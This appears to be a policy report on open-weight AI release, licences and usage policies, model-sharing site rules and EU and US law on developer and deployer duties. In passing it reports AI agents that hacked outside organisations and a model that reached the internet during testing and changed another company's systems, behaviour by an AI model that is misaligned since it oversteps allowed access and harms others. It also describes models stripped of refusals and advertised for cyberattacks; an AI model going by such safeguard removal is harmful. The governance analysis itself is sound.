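| Severe misuse, and skilled attackers are slow to find substitutes | Keep the weights private |

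As skilled attackers get faster at finding substitutes, withholding prevents less of the harm they do, and the case for release improves. In a simplified version of the model, release can become the better choice above a certain speed, but there may be no such speed. Even if skilled attackers could find a substitute instantly, release would still add opportunistic misuse and the lasting disadvantages of an irreversible decision. If these outweigh the benefits of release, withholding is better no matter how many rival models the attackers could use.

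Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an equally good model. Withholding then does nothing to the state, so release is better if

extra defence + other benefits − extra misuse > *ρ* × permanent loss

The three terms on the left are yearly amounts, and the discount rate *ρ* converts the one-time, permanent loss into a yearly amount too. With Commey's illustrative values, publishing with default safeguards adds 0.26 in other benefits and 0.21 in misuse, and the permanent loss is equivalent to 0.13 a year. Publishing is better if the extra defence is worth more than about 0.08. If there were twice as much opportunistic misuse, the extra defence would have to be worth about 0.29. Publishing can therefore be the wrong choice even if a company's enemies already have such a model.

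Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of values to see how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Publishing with default safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, private weights in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Private weights were best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and in 38.2% in the highest quarter. The speed of skilled attackers mattered less, with private weights best in 25.3% of cases when attackers were slowest and in 12.9% when they were fastest.

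Commey chose the ranges rather than estimating them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. Private weights were best in 32.3% of cases with wider ranges and 7.7% with narrower ones. The model is more useful for showing which facts the two sides would need to settle their dispute. Commey lists several that nobody has measured, including how long skilled attackers need to find a substitute, how many people misuse AI only because a model is free to download, and how often a defender's access to a model leads to a working protection.

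The companies in this dispute also have money at stake. Commey points out that private weights protect a developer's subscription income whether or not they make anyone safer, and that free weights can help it undercut a competitor. Commey therefore recommends that a developer state in writing, before it releases a model, whom it expects to delay or help, on what evidence, and what would change its mind. The developer should conduct a new review if new foreign weights appear, running costs fall sharply, or there are signs that people are removing the safeguards.

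## Do licences, usage policies and model-sharing sites bind deployers?

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the copies, but it can still attach terms to them. Suppose it wants to stop the shop in the earlier examples from letting anyone use its assistant for fraud. Three things could turn that wish into an obligation without a new law:

- The shop agrees to a contract, as it does when it opens an account for a developer's API.
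- The developer owns the copyright in the model and gives permission to copy it only on certain conditions.
- The site that distributes the model has its own rules and removes models or accounts that break them.

Contracts work fairly well on the developer's own service, because a deployer has to accept the terms to get an account and the developer can suspend that account without going to court. When a deployer downloads the weights instead, acceptance of the terms, the developer's control over access and enforcement are all weaker.

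### What the most downloaded models come with

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026:

| What came with the model | Models (of 500) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
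| Safety-related content in the model card | 376 | 75.2% |
| Permissive licence | 307 | 61.4% |
| Usage policy | 106 | 21.2% |

A permissive licence lets anyone use, change and share a model for almost any purpose, usually as long as they keep the attribution and licence text. The most common permissive licences were Apache 2.0 (223 models) and MIT (63), both written for ordinary software. Almost four in five models had no usage policy that the researchers could count, so most deployers were not bound by a list of forbidden uses.

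The figure for safety-related content is probably too high, because the researchers searched for keywords. One keyword, "capabilities", counts towards both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so a model card that mentions "coding capabilities" would be counted as covering both. Even genuine safety sections often contained only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, without describing what the developer had tested.

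Among the 500 models, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety keywords a model card contained. The developer mattered much more. Meta's and Google's cards contained many safety keywords, while Alibaba's cards for Qwen contained few. A deployer that picks a model for its popularity can't assume it will also get better safety advice.

### Why a usage policy may not bind the shop

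Chae and colleagues argue, mostly from US law, that even a published usage policy may have little force. Suppose a developer's website has a policy that forbids fraud, and the shop's owner downloads the developer's model under Apache 2.0 and uses it to write deceptive messages. The developer would face several difficulties in enforcing the policy.

Section 2 of Apache 2.0 grants everyone a perpetual, irrevocable right to copy, change and distribute the work. Section 4 sets conditions for passing it on, such as including a copy of the licence, but doesn't restrict how people use it. Chae and colleagues conclude that this leaves no room for limits on use, and that the licence will often override a policy that tries to add them. They also cite section 9 as showing that users need not accept anything, but that section is about warranties that a redistributor may offer. Their point still holds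 because nothing in Apache 2.0 requires the person downloading to accept terms. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a separate usage policy, so the argument also casts doubt on whether that policy is binding.

The developer could reply that the policy is a separate contract. A contract needs the shop's agreement, or at least clear notice of the terms, and US courts are generally sceptical of terms behind a link that users don't have to open. Chae and colleagues cite *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), in which a federal appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms linked from the bookseller's website. The developer's case would be much stronger if the shop had ticked a box to accept the policy before downloading.

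Copyright avoids the problem of consent, because anyone who copies a protected work needs permission, whether or not they have agreed to anything. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), another US appeals court let a programmer rely on copyright to enforce the conditions of an open-source licence. But this works only if copyright protects the model. US law requires a human author, and while people write software, a largely automatic training process sets a model's weights. No court has settled whether weights qualify, and Chae and colleagues think they are less likely to than code. If they don't, the shop never needed permission to copy them, and breaking the licence's conditions would not infringe copyright.

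A developer that includes its usage policy in the licence removes the conflict with Apache 2.0, but to enforce the policy it still needs either copyright in the model or the deployer's consent to the terms. It also has to show that the licence covers the model the deployer runs. This is easier for a lightly retrained copy than for a new model trained on the original's outputs, because it is unclear whether the new model counts as a derivative work.

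Finally, the developer has to find out about the breach, but it can't see what happens on the shop's server. In the invented calculation earlier, a 5% monthly risk of losing model access worth $20,000 was enough to make the shop add a filter. If the risk of being cut off were 0.1%, avoiding it would be worth $20 a month, and adding the filter would still leave the shop $880 a month worse off.

Chae and colleagues report no case of a developer enforcing a usage policy against someone who had downloaded its model. Doubt about whether a policy is legally enforceable can still favour the developer when the deployer is a large firm. A bank's lawyers, for example, would probably rather follow the policy than become the test case. The terms therefore have most influence over companies that were already unlikely to commit fraud.

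### How Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek differ

Developers structure their terms quite differently, though all four policies in the table restrict harm to others, law-breaking and deception. Chae and colleagues compared the main terms as of around January 2026.

| Model family | Where the policy is | Further restrictions include | Stated consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Inside the licence | Failing to make required disclosures | The licence ends |
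| Gemma (Google) | Separate document, part of the terms of use | Sexually explicit content | Google may restrict use |
| DeepSeek, under its own licence | Attached to the licence | Military use, discrimination, some automated decisions | DeepSeek may restrict use |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | On a website; neither the model cards nor the licence refers to it | High-risk uses, abuse of the platform | Warnings, removal and similar steps |

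Meta's arrangement is the strongest of these because anyone who reads the licence also finds the policy, and a breach ends permission to use the model. Google can refuse to serve a customer of its own cloud, but it can restrict a copy of Gemma on a deployer's own server only by asking or suing.

DeepSeek's terms depend on the model. It released R1, its best-known model, under the MIT licence in January 2025. Some of its smaller models are distilled, meaning that DeepSeek trained another company's model on answers from one of its own. These come under both the MIT licence and the original company's terms, so a deployer that uses a distilled version of Llama has to check both.

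Qwen shows that where a developer puts its usage policy can matter a lot. Qwen models made up 96 of the 500, and most were under Apache 2.0. The researchers left Alibaba's policy out of their count because nothing directs people who download Qwen to it. Counting it would have almost doubled the share of models with a usage policy, from 21.2% to 40.4%. If the legal argument above is right, a Qwen user such as Airbnb may have few obligations to Alibaba beyond attribution.

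These policies also mostly forbid uses and seldom require safeguards. A fraudster who runs Llama for phishing breaks Meta's rules, but a shop that runs it without a filter may not. The version of Meta's policy that Chae and colleagues propose as a standard comes closest to imposing a duty, because it includes a promise not to "allow others to use" the model for forbidden purposes. A developer could argue that a shop allows fraud if it leaves its assistant open and never checks, but the shop could answer that it didn't know about the fraud. A clause that named the safeguard, like the one on human oversight in Amazon's Ergo licence, would leave less room for dispute.

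### Terms that disappear on the way to the deployer

Many deployers get a model as part of someone else's software, and the model's terms may not come with it. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They searched Python code on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, for the names of 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" on Hugging Face. They checked that the code ran the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. They found 136,375 software projects that used 6,999 of the models, and could compare the model's licence with the project's for 362,424 links.

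By their rules, 35.5% of the links broke the model's licence. In 85% of the violations, the model had a licence written for AI, typically with limits on use, and the project had a permissive licence without those limits. Only 0.4% of projects that used a model with an AI licence kept a licence of that type.

The violation rate depends heavily on which compatibility rules are used. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two older compatibility tables to the same stage, they found violations in only 1.1% and 3.2% of links. Those tables were designed for ordinary software licences and mostly don't cover limits on use, so the researchers consider their own stricter table more accurate. Without the one dominant pattern, the rate under their table would be about 5%.

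The argument is good, since many AI licences do require people to pass the terms on. But a project's code often contains only the model's name and downloads the model from Hugging Face when it starts. A programmer who puts an MIT licence on that code may not mean it to cover the model. The 35.5% figure is therefore better evidence that limits on use go unmentioned than that a third of these projects broke the law. It also comes from public code, much of which may never have become a product.

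The loss still matters for the legal argument. If a contractor built the shop's assistant from one of these projects, the shop would run a Llama model without ever seeing Meta's policy, and Meta would struggle to show that the shop had notice of it.

Developers are careless with their own licences too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 models and datasets that leading organisations on Hugging Face had labelled with a permissive licence. Only 7 (1.5%) came with both the licence text and a copyright notice. None of the 116 from Google or the 5 from OpenAI did. Including the text and notice is among the easiest licence terms to satisfy, so small deployers are unlikely to keep track of longer and vaguer ones.

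*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) concludes that a rights holder who needs compliance further down the chain can't rely on licence labels, and should add a contract or gated access. With gated access, people must identify themselves or accept terms before they can download the files. Gated access would fix the weakness over consent for people who download the files this way, but not for people who get a copy from one of them.

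### What Hugging Face forbids

A site that distributes models can act faster than a court. Hugging Face had more than 3 million models and 18 million users in September 2026, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Its *Terms of Service* make the site's policies part of the agreement with users.

Hugging Face can remove content or disable access to it, and suspend or close accounts, according to ConductAtlas' archived copy of the *Hugging Face Content Policy* from August 2026. Before uploading anything, users must take steps to reduce the risk that people could use it to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The policy also prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code.

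These rules mainly govern people who share models, and a takedown doesn't affect copies that deployers already have. The policy also treats using the site as agreement. That may be enough for someone with an account, but it is weaker evidence of consent from a visitor who only downloads a file.

Hugging Face does act when the danger is in the file itself. Dobler (2026), in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*, reported in November that the site had blocked five models containing hidden commands meant to start malware on the user's computer. Software can look for such commands, and eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes in *Hugging Face* that an outside security company scans the site's models for malicious code. This kind of scan would not flag a model that has only lost its refusals, because that change adds no malicious code.

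### Models stripped of their safeguards

Hugging Face listed about 600 models modified by one popular method of removing refusals in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to WNYC. In July, more than 6,500 models on the site had labels indicating missing safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer. That is about 0.2% of the models on the site.

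Stokel-Walker found that in early October Hugging Face had removed one modified model whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. Other models modified by the same person were still available in November, as were similarly advertised models from other people. The makers of one said they had tested it by generating ransomware and software that records keystrokes. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

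The policy's wording may explain some of this. It prohibits content *designed* for attacks, and someone who removes a model's refusals hasn't necessarily designed it for any particular use. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the process just "turns a model into an answering machine." On that reading, the October model broke the policy because its name revealed its purpose. But this doesn't explain why other models with equally plain advertising stayed up. A rule that depends on advertising is also easy to evade by choosing a less explicit name.

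GitHub's similar rule, *Synthetic media and AI tools*, bans projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the use of AI for three types of material, including child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub considers how the makers have configured and marketed a project, which should catch more projects than a test of design alone, but the rule doesn't cover hacking tools.

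Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering the modified model to everyone is a different matter. Sokhansanj found that a few accounts supply most of the downloads of modified models, so a site could make these models much less readily available by acting against those accounts. Doing so would also take the models away from security researchers and others with good reasons to use them.

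Some of the models that a site removed would reappear elsewhere. Civitai, another model-sharing site, changed its policy and deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users then uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face. The developer of the removal tool has told WNYC that he is working to keep it available in case sites take such models down.

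### Tools that run on Hugging Face itself

Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, which are small applications that people publish on the site and visitors can use in a web browser. It hosts these applications as well as offering files for download, so it could stop a harmful one from running.

For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics tested nine leading image-editing tools on Hugging Face. It gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person and a single plain request to undress the person, and seven complied. Only 3% of the tools in the report had any moderation, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). Figures for how many deployers add a safeguard are rare, but this one covers only one type of tool on one site, and the publishers of these tools are often hobbyists.

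Two days after WIRED reported the findings, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter to Hugging Face that cited them alongside the site's content policy. In August, AI Forensics said it had built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of producing such images. Hugging Face could therefore check what these tools do instead of relying on their makers' descriptions. The same approach might work for stripped models. A site could send each suspected model a fixed set of harmful requests and count the refusals, though it would still have to decide what to do with a model that answers every request.

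### A licence written for models

Chae and colleagues propose changes to the documents that come with a model. Developers would add a standard safety section to the model card. They would disclose which other models influenced theirs, how they trained it to refuse, and how it behaved under realistic misuse, such as a harmful request disguised as role-play. They would also adopt a common usage policy, for which Chae and colleagues suggest Meta's Llama 4 policy, and replace the Apache 2.0 licence with a revised version.

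The revision makes the usage policy an exhibit to the licence and gives it priority over the broad permissions in the rest of the text. The developer could end the licence immediately after a serious breach, and the deployer would then have to stop using and distributing the model. The licence would also cover "intellectual property or other rights", not just copyright, which would help if weights turn out to be protected by something other than copyright. Anyone who passed the model on would have to include the licence.

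This would end the conflict between licence and policy, and it would help with notice because the two would be distributed together. It would not prove that the shop had agreed, or show the developer what the shop was doing. The researchers accept that lawsuits will often be impractical. They suggest making people acknowledge the safety information before they download, letting users report misuse, making well-documented models more visible, and having sites remove models that are repeatedly involved in misuse. They admit that nobody has measured whether any of this reduces misuse, and propose comparing misuse rates across models with better and worse documentation.

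Required disclosures to consumers, such as privacy notices, often fail because people don't read them. Chae and colleagues reply that model documents are written for more sophisticated readers. This is less convincing than their other replies to critics because, although it may be true of a bank, small deployers have little time for documentation, and the proposed safety section runs to several pages of tables and tick-boxes. Chae and colleagues do recommend limiting the amount of detail.

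### The open-source objection

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely accepted definition of open source, does not approve licences that discriminate between fields of use. A licence that bans military or medical use therefore can't be open source under that definition. Supporters of the rule want anyone to be able to build on a work without asking whether its author approves of the purpose.

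A modifier who combines two models under different licences has to obey both lists of forbidden uses, and so does everyone who builds on the result. If one list bans military work and the other bans sexually explicit content, the combined model can't be used for either. Copyleft licences such as the GPL require modified versions to carry the same terms and forbid extra restrictions, so they can't be combined with a use limit. A researcher who is unsure whether a list covers an experiment may drop the experiment, but the list won't stop fraudsters, because they won't read it.

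Critics also object to who writes the rules. Klyman's 2024 study of usage policies, which Chae and colleagues cite, found that private companies set them alone and that forbidden uses differ substantially between developers. Klyman argues that such restrictions are defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. A ban on making child abuse material easily meets these conditions, but the ban on "inappropriate" content in DeepSeek's licence probably doesn't.

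Chae and colleagues reply that clear limits would make researchers more certain of what is allowed, and that a narrow list aimed at high-risk uses would leave most work unaffected. This reasonably answers the worry about research, provided that the list stays narrow, but it doesn't help with the fraudster.

Use limits may work mainly by giving model-sharing sites a reason to act. In one older case, a co-founder of Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing. The co-founder said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of separate software behind the model, as well as Hugging Face's own rule against impersonation without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that similar models of Joe Biden stayed on the site.

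## Whom does the law hold responsible?

A licence binds only people who accept it or who need the developer's permission to copy the model. Legislation can bind the shop without its consent, and can limit how much of the protection a developer may leave to the shop. The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States put most duties on developers and some on companies that use AI for sensitive decisions, and they leave much of the rest to the courts. They do not require an ordinary shop to filter its customers' messages.

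### Three ways to assign the duty

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares three approaches that governments could take. Its proposals cover only companies that modify a model, so a shop that uses a model as it is and merely skips a filter falls outside them. Modifiers include anyone who builds software around a model to change what it can do, which might cover a shop that connects its assistant to a refund system. Most of the paper's arguments also apply to deployers that use a model unchanged.

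A government could regulate modifiers directly. A regulator could then act against a contractor who strips out a model's refusals, without waiting for the developer. Honest modifiers would learn what to check, and the government would know who they are even if it only required them to register. The main difficulty is the number of modifiers. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from just over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Compliance would be hardest for small companies, and some would ignore the rules because they didn't expect anyone to check. Others might do harm without knowing it, since further training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

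Alternatively, a government could make developers responsible for limiting what modifiers do. Developers could check who their customers are, monitor training jobs, and leave a safety margin in their risk assessments for improvements others make later. Many developers already do some of this, and there are few enough of them for a regulator to supervise. But the regulator would have no direct power over a modifier who got around the controls, and a company could set up a subsidiary to do training that the law forbids the parent to do. Developers might also overreact by banning useful modifications or storing customers' conversations for long periods. Most of these measures are impractical once anyone can download the model.

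The remaining approach is for governments to create no new duties, publish voluntary guidance, and leave the rest to tort law, under which people can claim compensation from someone who carelessly harmed them. Tort law can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw, and it costs careful companies little. Guidance can also influence what a court regards as reasonable care. However, deployers can ignore the guidance. An injured customer may be unable to prove what went wrong inside a system that only the companies can inspect, and courts take years to settle new questions.

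Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance now and, when they regulate developers, require them to consider how others might modify their models. Governments should regulate modifiers only if harm from modified models continues despite these steps, and then only a few modifiers. A modifier would have duties if it changed a model that the law already covered and either knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way or had another reason to think it had made the risk unacceptable. It would have to register, then show that its version was still safe enough or that it had added protections. Williams and colleagues would consider an exemption where the developer had shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss are the sort of evidence that could support such an exemption.

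This order is sensible for small companies, but it means waiting to regulate modifiers until there is evidence of harm, and that evidence may never accumulate. The paper acknowledges that verified examples of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the damage. For example, investigators may not be able to tell which model wrote a phishing email.

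### Who checks a modified aircraft?

Williams and colleagues describe how aviation has long dealt with a similar problem. An aircraft needs a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets the safety rules, before anyone can use it commercially. If another company later wants to sell winglets (upturned wing tips that save fuel) for that aircraft, it must obtain a supplemental type certificate. It has to test and document how the winglets affect the whole aircraft, because a well-made part can still make a plane unsafe. The aviation authority then decides whether the modified design is airworthy. The modifier is therefore responsible for the tests, even though the original manufacturer knows the aircraft best. Minor changes face lighter requirements, and a fundamental redesign may need a new type certificate.

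The contractor who retrains the shop's model on old support emails is like the winglet company. Under a similar system, the contractor would test the whole retrained model, including checking whether it still refused to write phishing emails, and an authority would review the results if the change was major.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Most AI models have no equivalent of a type certificate, so there is no approved original to compare a modified model with. Someone who modifies a model can also send copies to a million people overnight, which is impossible with an airliner. Leaving out a filter is closer to an airline skipping maintenance than to a modification, and aviation law makes the airline responsible for maintenance. AI law has few such operating rules for ordinary deployers.

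### What EU law requires of developers

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a model like gpt-oss is the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. A company that builds a product on the model and offers it under its own name can be the provider of an AI *system*, and a company that uses a system in its work is a "deployer". The shop could be both a system provider and a deployer if it built its own assistant.

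Article 53 requires developers to give documentation to companies that build on their models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation includes the model's intended tasks, usage policy, integration instructions, and information about its training data. Developers must provide it without being asked and keep it up to date. The shop should therefore receive enough information to understand the model's limits, but Article 53 does not require it to follow the developer's advice.

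Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly those as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model against attacks, assess and reduce serious risks to the EU as a whole, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat these duties as continuous for as long as the model is in use. A developer that runs the model itself can fulfil them by improving a filter, but it is much less clear how it would fulfil them for copies on other people's computers.

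The law exempts developers of open-source models from preparing the documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model, and from appointing an EU representative if they are based outside the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Other models qualify only if their weights and basic technical information are public and their licence lets people freely use, change and share them. A model can lose the exemption if its licence excludes commercial use, for example, but the Commission accepts narrow safety restrictions on dangerous uses.

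A shop that downloads a smaller open-source model needs good advice most, since nobody else will run safeguards for it, yet the law guarantees it less documentation than a shop that rents a closed model. The Act's reasoning is that open-source models are already transparent because their weights are public. Public weights may be enough for a researcher, but a small shop can't tell from them which filter it needs.

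### When does a modifier become a provider?

Someone who modifies a model can take on a developer's duties, but rarely does. Under the Commission's guidelines, the indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find or estimate that figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Even above the threshold, most documentation and copyright duties cover only the changes. Someone who modifies a systemic-risk model would also have to assess and reduce the risks of the new version.

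If a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a modifier would reach the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. According to research cited by Williams and colleagues, further training typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. If cost is proportional to computing, someone who trained the model further only to remove its refusals would use less than 3 × 10²³ operations, which is less than a thirtieth of the threshold.

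The threshold therefore exempts the shop's contractor, which seems right, but also the person who removes a model's safeguards and publishes it for everyone. The proposal by Williams and colleagues would treat the two differently because responsibility would depend on whether the modifier knowingly altered the safeguards. The European Commission could perhaps apply the Act to the second person anyway. Under its guidelines, a modifier's status depends on a significant change in the model's capabilities or systemic risk, and the computing threshold is only indicative. But the Commission states that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

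### What EU law requires of deployers

Deployers have heavier duties when they use AI for purposes the Act classifies as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who can have a loan. Article 26 requires them to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. For these uses, the Act makes several safeguards that developers recommend into legal duties. A returns assistant would normally not count as high-risk.

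These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Developers' duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 |
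| Most transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to an AI | August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| Developers' duties for models released before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027 (postponed from August 2, 2026) |
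| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 (postponed) |

*EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, points out that the amendments did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. So for now, the Act's timetable is more demanding for developers than for deployers.

The July amendments also changed what happens when someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. If the shop adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of the new system, and the original provider must supply documentation, explain known faults and give the shop technical access for testing. These duties address deployers' frequent lack of information about the systems they use. But the original provider can avoid them by clearly stating that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, and cautious providers will presumably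 include that statement in every contract.

The shop already has smaller duties, but they do not require it to add a filter. It must support its staff's understanding of AI, although the amended text does not require any particular level of knowledge. It may also have to ensure that customers know they are talking to a machine.

### A ban that depends on safeguards

The ban that took effect on December 2 is the closest EU law comes to a compulsory filter. It covers systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also covers systems that can predictably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list safeguards such as removing training data, training the model to refuse, filtering, and detecting abuse.

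Suppose the shop sells clothes and adds a feature that shows customers how they would look in them. The shop builds the feature on an image model and offers it under its own name, which probably makes the shop a provider. If customers can easily use the feature to undress a neighbour in a photo, the shop breaks the law unless it has adequate protections. It can't simply point to the developer's advice, because the advice does not replace those protections.

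Under the ban, whoever offers the product must add safeguards, and users are responsible only if they use it in order to make the forbidden material. A photographer who buys an editing tool without safeguards and uses it only for landscapes has done nothing wrong, even if the tool's provider has. The photographer also doesn't break the rule if the tool produces a forbidden image by accident.

This is a useful model for other harms, but sexual images are an unusually easy case. Almost everyone agrees on what the system should not produce, and a regulator can test a tool with a few requests. A rule against "harmful business emails" would be much harder to write or check. Open-weight releases are difficult even for sexual images, because under the regulation, what a provider can reasonably do to correct misuse depends partly on how the model was released.

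### Has anyone enforced these rules?

The Commission can now inspect models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On August 24, three weeks after these powers took effect, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. A company that never received the required documentation could presumably use this channel to complain.

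The first test of the rules concerns developers' own conduct. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) notes that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. One issue is whether it covers a model that escapes during testing. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it does, because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, but a court might disagree.

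No fine under the rules for general-purpose models appears to have become public by early December. There is also no sign yet of a case against a deployer for leaving out a recommended safeguard, which is unsurprising because few deployers have a legal duty to use one. Future cases may involve two authorities, because the AI Office supervises OpenAI's models and the products OpenAI builds on them, while a national authority would usually supervise the shop's assistant. In a dispute over which company should have added a filter, each authority could therefore have only part of the evidence, although the law requires them to cooperate.

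### State law and court rulings in the United States

The US has no comprehensive federal AI law, so states have filled part of the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and describe each new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The act defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It does not require a shop that deploys a model to add safeguards, and an injury to one customer is far below its threshold.

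Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, covers both developers and deployers. It prohibits certain intentional abuses, such as building or using AI to encourage self-harm or crime. A company is not liable simply because someone else used its system in a forbidden way. Because the act focuses on intent, a deployer that carelessly leaves out a filter probably doesn't violate it.

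A 2024 Colorado law divided responsibility in more detail. Developers would have to tell deployers about known risks, and deployers would have to manage those risks and assess the effects on people. The legislature later changed the law's timetable. The law's main duties concern important decisions, such as those on jobs and loans, so they wouldn't require a filter on a returns assistant.

Courts have begun to consider whether a supplier can be liable for AI that another company deploys. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the maker of software that employers used to screen candidates. In 2024, a federal court in California let the discrimination claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her son, who had used the chatbot service Character.AI. In 2025, a federal court in Florida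 let her also pursue claims against Google, in part because Google had allegedly helped build its technology into the service.

These rulings let the cases proceed without finding the suppliers liable, and the companies in the Florida case later agreed to settle. But they show that a supplier can't assume it is safe from liability because another company's name is on the product. They offer weaker support for claims against the developer of a downloaded model. Workday's software allegedly did the employers' screening, and Google allegedly helped build the chatbot service, whereas OpenAI may not even know that a particular shop is using gpt-oss.

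### Should the federal review include open-weight models?

The US government has also set up a voluntary safety review of new models, but little about it is public. The review apparently leaves out open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) considers this a mistake. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on such models but argues that their everyday use carries the same foreseeable risks as that of closed models. Publishing the weights is a separate business decision.

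During cybersecurity testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of a testing company's mistake and changed another company's systems. Meta plans to release the weights of the next version. MacCarthy argues that it would make no sense to test that version less rigorously because anyone will be able to download it.

Critics reply that a review achieves little if people can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove protections from closed models, either by training them further or by training another model on their outputs. This understates the difference between open and closed models, because the developer of a closed model can monitor training jobs on its own service and close the customer's account. Training another model on the outputs also leaves the original model's safeguards in place.

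The argument about everyday use is stronger. A review could find faults that would otherwise harm the customers of companies that leave a model's refusals in place. If reviews leave these models out, the government checks fewest of the models whose deployers must provide most of the protection. The House chairs' report on Chinese models shows that large American companies are among those affected.

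A review has little force unless the government can act against a model that fails. MacCarthy therefore wants a ban on dangerous models, enforced through sites such as Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. This would not erase existing copies, but it could stop ordinary businesses from using them. MacCarthy compares the ban to gun control, which saves lives even though some people evade it. Companies beyond the reach of US law are a harder problem, and the proposed solution is cooperation with China. Requiring every model sold in the US to pass the same review might give China a reason to cooperate, but Chinese developers might also ignore the American market and keep publishing their weights elsewhere.

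### A shop that ignored a warning

Suppose the shop sells cleaning products and runs an unmodified model through the developer's API. The developer recommends a filter for questions about dangerous chemicals and emails the shop to warn that its assistant sometimes gives unsafe answers without one. The shop does nothing. A customer then asks whether bleach is safe to mix with a descaler, and the assistant wrongly says yes. The customer breathes in chlorine gas and spends a week in hospital.

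| Rules | The shop | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably no breach | Probably no breach if it supplied the required documentation |
| New EU product liability rules | Possibly liable as maker of the assistant | Possibly liable as maker of a defective component |
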